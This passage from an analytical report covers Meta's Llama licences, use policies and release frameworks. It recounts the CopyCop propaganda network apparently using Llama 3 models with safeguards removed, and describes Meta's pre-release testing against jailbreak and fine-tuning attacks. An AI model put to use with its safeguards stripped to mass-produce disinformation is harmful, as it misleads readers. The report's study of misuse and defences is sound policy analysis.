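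OpenAI could not verify the sales claims or tell whether anyone had used the code, so the case is evidence of a planned tool but perhaps not of a working one. OpenAI banned the accounts, which cut the operators off from ChatGPT but could not affect any copy of Llama they had. The full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), describes the "unique vantage point" that developers have when people use their services for several parts of an operation. Meta had no such view of how the operators used Llama. The case came to light because the code was taken to ChatGPT, which OpenAI was monitoring.

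The best evidence of Llama's operational use concerns Russia. CopyCop is a covert network that publishes propaganda against Ukraine and Western governments on websites posing as local news outlets. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future attributes more than 300 sites set up that year to the network. It judges that CopyCop probably writes articles using Llama 3 models with the safeguards removed.

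The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that the network ran its own AI servers, and Recorded Future later found clues to which model it used. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom Recorded Future identifies as an operator of the sites, spoke at a public event in January 2025 about an "uncensored" version of Llama. In a French television interview, his screen showed a script that called Ollama. Some articles still contained comments generated by the model, including one about its knowledge cutoff date. Recorded Future used that date to narrow the candidates to two altered Llama models popular on Hugging Face, though it considers the match only likely.

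If the identification is right, this breaks the ban on disinformation, and the network's sites were already reaching readers. Recorded Future concludes that the operators very likely ran their own models instead of relying on commercial services, and Dougan had publicly complained of Western bias in existing models. Running Llama privately also meant that no company could stop the work by closing their accounts. However, removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions. Some of the model's replies to instructions to rewrite an article in a set format were requests for clarification. The network published these replies, which were among the stray remarks that helped investigators.

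## How Meta changed the rules after 2023

CopyCop probably used models whose safeguards had been removed, but removing safeguards did not in itself break Meta's rules for Llama 3. Meta seems not to have banned this until September 2024, when it released Llama 3.2 with a heavily revised Acceptable Use Policy.

### New prohibitions

Each Llama release has its own use policy. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same four groups of prohibited uses and the same military clause as the Llama 2 policy. Meta's *USE POLICY* for Llama 3.1 also has only four groups. Most of the changes came in the version after Llama 3.1.

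| Release | Date | Changes to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | None of substance |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | No new group of prohibited uses |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Ban on removing safeguards; mention of US laws on biological and chemical weapons; fifth group, on third-party tools; no rights to multimodal models for EU companies and residents |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | Keeps the EU restriction |
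| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Keeps the EU restriction and the ban on military use |

The ban on removing safeguards covers anyone who intentionally bypasses Meta's safety measures or usage restrictions, or enables functions that Meta has disabled. It suits open weights better than most of the policy does, because people often post altered models publicly, and Meta can now object to the changes without showing that anyone used the model for harm. If the Heretic project's models came from Llama 3.2 or later, this clause would have given Meta a clear basis for its legal notice. The clause also covers researchers who remove safeguards to study them.

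The weapons laws now cited in the military clause, alongside the arms-export rules, are the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997. They add little, because the policy already prohibited criminal activity of any kind. In the new fifth group, Meta's *USE POLICY* for Llama 3.2 forbids using the model with outside tools designed to produce unlawful content, or presenting their output as connected with Meta.

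The EU restriction, by contrast, manages Meta's legal risk. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because it feared breaching privacy law there. The policy therefore grants no rights in these models to people who live in the EU or companies based there. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page for developers explains that an American firm can still sell a product built on the models to European customers, and can have staff in its EU offices work on it. A French hobbyist has no licence to experiment with the same models at home. The clause does little to prevent misuse, because it restricts someone planning a fraud no more in Paris than in New York.

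The restriction on EU use has also confused users. A Hugging Face user, ptrdvn, asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether it applied to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Meta replied that the model handles only text.

The FAQ also interprets some of the older prohibitions. Disinformation includes material that misleads people even if nobody intended it to. An electricity company may use Llama, but not to manage the grid, because that would count as operating critical infrastructure.

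Meta left the means of enforcement almost unchanged. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), Meta still "may terminate" the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. The copy of the Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, an archive of software licences, lists the same four reporting channels that Meta described to the UK government.

The new prohibitions also apply to only some of the Llama models in circulation. The Llama 3.2 licence refers to the policy for Llama 3.2, and someone who prefers the older rules can keep using Llama 3. Meta could try to rewrite the policy for an old release, since each policy gives the location of its "most recent copy", but a user could reply that they had agreed to the earlier text. Meta can also steer people towards newer models. It has removed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from its own download page and recommends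 Llama 3.3 instead, for better performance, but anyone who already has the older model can keep using it under its older terms.

### The national-security exception

On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta announced that the US military could use Llama. Clegg, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, offered the model to government agencies working on defence and national security and to the companies that support them. Nick Clegg was then Meta's president of global affairs. He named 14 partners:

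- the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril
- the defence and data contractors Palantir, Scale AI, Leidos and Booz Allen
- the consultancies Accenture Federal Services and Deloitte
- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Databricks and Snowflake

Some of the work Clegg described was routine. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it on secure clouds for sensitive government data. Scale AI's work was much closer to combat, since it was fine-tuning Llama for missions such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.

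Clegg did not name America's "closest allies" in his post. According to press reports at the time, Meta made the same offer to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. In September 2025 it extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions. A French defence contractor that wanted to use Llama 4, whose models are all multimodal, would seem to need Meta to waive both the military clause and the EU restriction.

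Clegg argued that the world will probably settle on one open standard for AI models, as it did with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States takes part. He said that standard will become part of the world's infrastructure, manufacturing, finance and online commerce. China is investing heavily in open models, so he thought democracies would benefit if American ones succeeded, and he expected public-sector use to help. He added that countries should use AI for national security in line with international law and the principles that the United States and many allies have endorsed.

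This is a better argument for spreading American models than for lifting a ban on military use. Businesses could make Llama a world standard without help from armies. Open release also gives China the same model, as the reports about Chinese military researchers had just shown. Clegg did not explain why Meta had banned military use or what had changed.

He also did not mention the Acceptable Use Policy. The licence for Llama 3.2, the newest version at the time, requires every user to follow the policy and makes no exception for governments. Some of the partners' work might have been allowed anyway, if the policy's military clause covers only activities that risk death or injury. Oracle could have argued that summarising documents risks neither. But maintenance manuals for military aircraft probably fall under the US arms-export rules, which the clause mentions separately, and under any reading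 the clause prohibits planning military operations.

Meta most likely relies on its rights as the model's owner to make the exception. The Community License is non-exclusive, so Meta can sign a separate agreement with Lockheed Martin on different terms, or waive the military clause in writing. No such agreement is publicly known. Without one, a partner accused of a breach could point out that Meta had publicly invited the use. Meta also has no duty to end anyone's licence, so it could choose not to enforce the clause.

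In its FAQ, Meta now invites government agencies and their partners to write in about uses that the policy prohibits, and promises to consider them "on a case-by-case basis". It is unclear whether Meta offered this in November 2024.

One argument for the exception is that owners routinely license selectively. Meta already requires the largest technology companies to ask for permission. A general ban with individual exceptions would let it refuse the PLA while supplying the Pentagon, which a company has reason to want if it thinks some armed forces are more lawful than others.

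The objection is that the published rule no longer describes what Meta allows. The Llama 4 policy, which Meta issued five months after Clegg's post, forbids military use. It does not mention that Meta permits such use for a group of governments and contractors, or state the conditions. A contractor outside that group cannot tell whether the ban is negotiable. Meta's complaint about Chinese military use has also changed from an objection to any use of Llama for war to an objection to who uses it.

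The exception is probably legally sound, but Meta failed to disclose in the military clause that exceptions exist. It could have fixed this with a few words like those already in the clause on very large companies, which withholds rights "unless or until Meta otherwise expressly grants" them.

### From the Responsible Use Guide to the Developer Use Guide

Meta updated its Responsible Use Guide for developers in September 2024 to cover Llama 3.2, which included the first multimodal Llama models and two small text models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Meta warned that the small models would not suit every purpose and directed developers to the model card for intended uses. It also told them to apply "system-level safeguards", meaning protections around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs.

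The current version is called the Developer Use Guide. Meta writes in its FAQ that developers "should" use the guide's best practices, whereas use of the models is "subject to" the licence and the policy. Following the guide is therefore still optional.

### Deciding before release

The larger change since 2023 is in what Meta does before it releases a model. In its answers to the UK government, Meta accepted that some models might be unsuitable for open release but gave no test for identifying them. It published one in February 2025 in its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta pledged not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe in either area unless it could first reduce the risk.

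Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, a post of 8 April 2026, accompanied a second version under a new name. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds a third danger, that people lose control of an AI system. Meta tests each advanced model, usually before adding safeguards, and assigns it one of three risk levels:

- **Moderate or lower.** The model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes that Meta has described. Meta may release it.
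- **High.** Releasing the model could contribute substantially to one. Meta will release it only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical.** Even developing the model further could contribute substantially, or releasing it would make a catastrophe possible that nothing else would and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Meta will then continue development only if it judges the risk acceptable.

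Meta's tests depend on how it plans to release a model. For a model behind an API, testers assume an attacker can send prompts and try jailbreaks. They assume the attacker can also train the model further if its weights will be open, and Meta does its own training on dangerous subjects to estimate the most the model could do after such an attack. This is the right test for a downloadable model, because a safeguard that fine-tuning can remove gives little protection.

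The cybersecurity tests begin with simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of those in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back the planned release until the model has tried harder challenges. These include breaking into a realistic company network without setting off alarms.

For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of an acceptable result on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The model should respond safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and at least 40% of the time when people try to defeat its safeguards. A model could therefore pass while responding unsafely to up to 60% of those attacks. Meta says it may set a stricter standard where the risk is greater. It would need to do so for open-weight models, since attackers can retrain them as well as prompt them.

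Withholding a model works better than a use policy against people who ignore licences, because they cannot misuse weights that Meta has kept. But to decide whether to release a model, Meta has to predict what people will do with it over many years, including with tools that appear later, and it cannot take the weights back if it is wrong. Meta's own Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk make that decision.

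The framework also covers far fewer harms than the policy. Meta considers only outcomes that are catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Very large automated scams can qualify, but a military chatbot, a police surveillance tool and a network of propaganda sites almost certainly would not. The framework would therefore have allowed Meta to release every Llama model described in connection with China and Russia. The licence and the policy remain the main restraint on those uses.

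### The Muse models

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signalled a more selective approach to open release, saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as its AI grew more powerful (Fortune, 2025). Meta initially kept its next family of models, Muse, closed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant, where Meta controls access.

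Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, and by late 2026 its main language models fell under several different sets of terms:

| Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 series | Open | Community License and Acceptable Use Policy for each version |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September 2026) | Closed at release | Meta's terms of service |
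| Muse Wonder (October 2026) | Closed | Meta's terms of service |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Open | Muse Model License |

Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a user's own computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as suited to coding, document analysis and personal assistants. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard software licence that lists no forbidden uses and grants rights irrevocably. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, who called the terms "markedly different from Llama" because they contain no commercial restrictions.

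It is unclear whether other rules also apply. *Meta AI*, a page by the model-hosting company Baseten, mentions a "usage policy" alongside the licence but does not make clear whose it is. If Apache 2.0 is the only agreement, an army could use Muse Glimmer without breaching any terms, and Meta could not end its licence for doing so. Meta would then have given up, for this model, the kind of rules it presented to the UK government in 2023. That may be reasonable for a model that adds little to what criminals and armies can already get elsewhere.

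Meta has been more cautious with its stronger models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In October, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta intends to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Because Meta runs these models itself, it can monitor their use, and its framework commits it to watching for malicious cyber activity across its products.

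Muse Spark Open, the most capable Muse model with open weights, has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the new Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The announcement does not mention prohibited uses, although the licence itself may list some.

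Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, and judged that the model met the release thresholds of the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently the successor to version 2. The model card, published with the model on 15 October, gave detailed results, but Meta said only that the full evaluation report would come "soon". Outsiders therefore could not examine the complete case for releasing the weights until after Meta could no longer withdraw them.

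Meta still offers Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site, and each remains under its own licence and policy, including the ban on military use.
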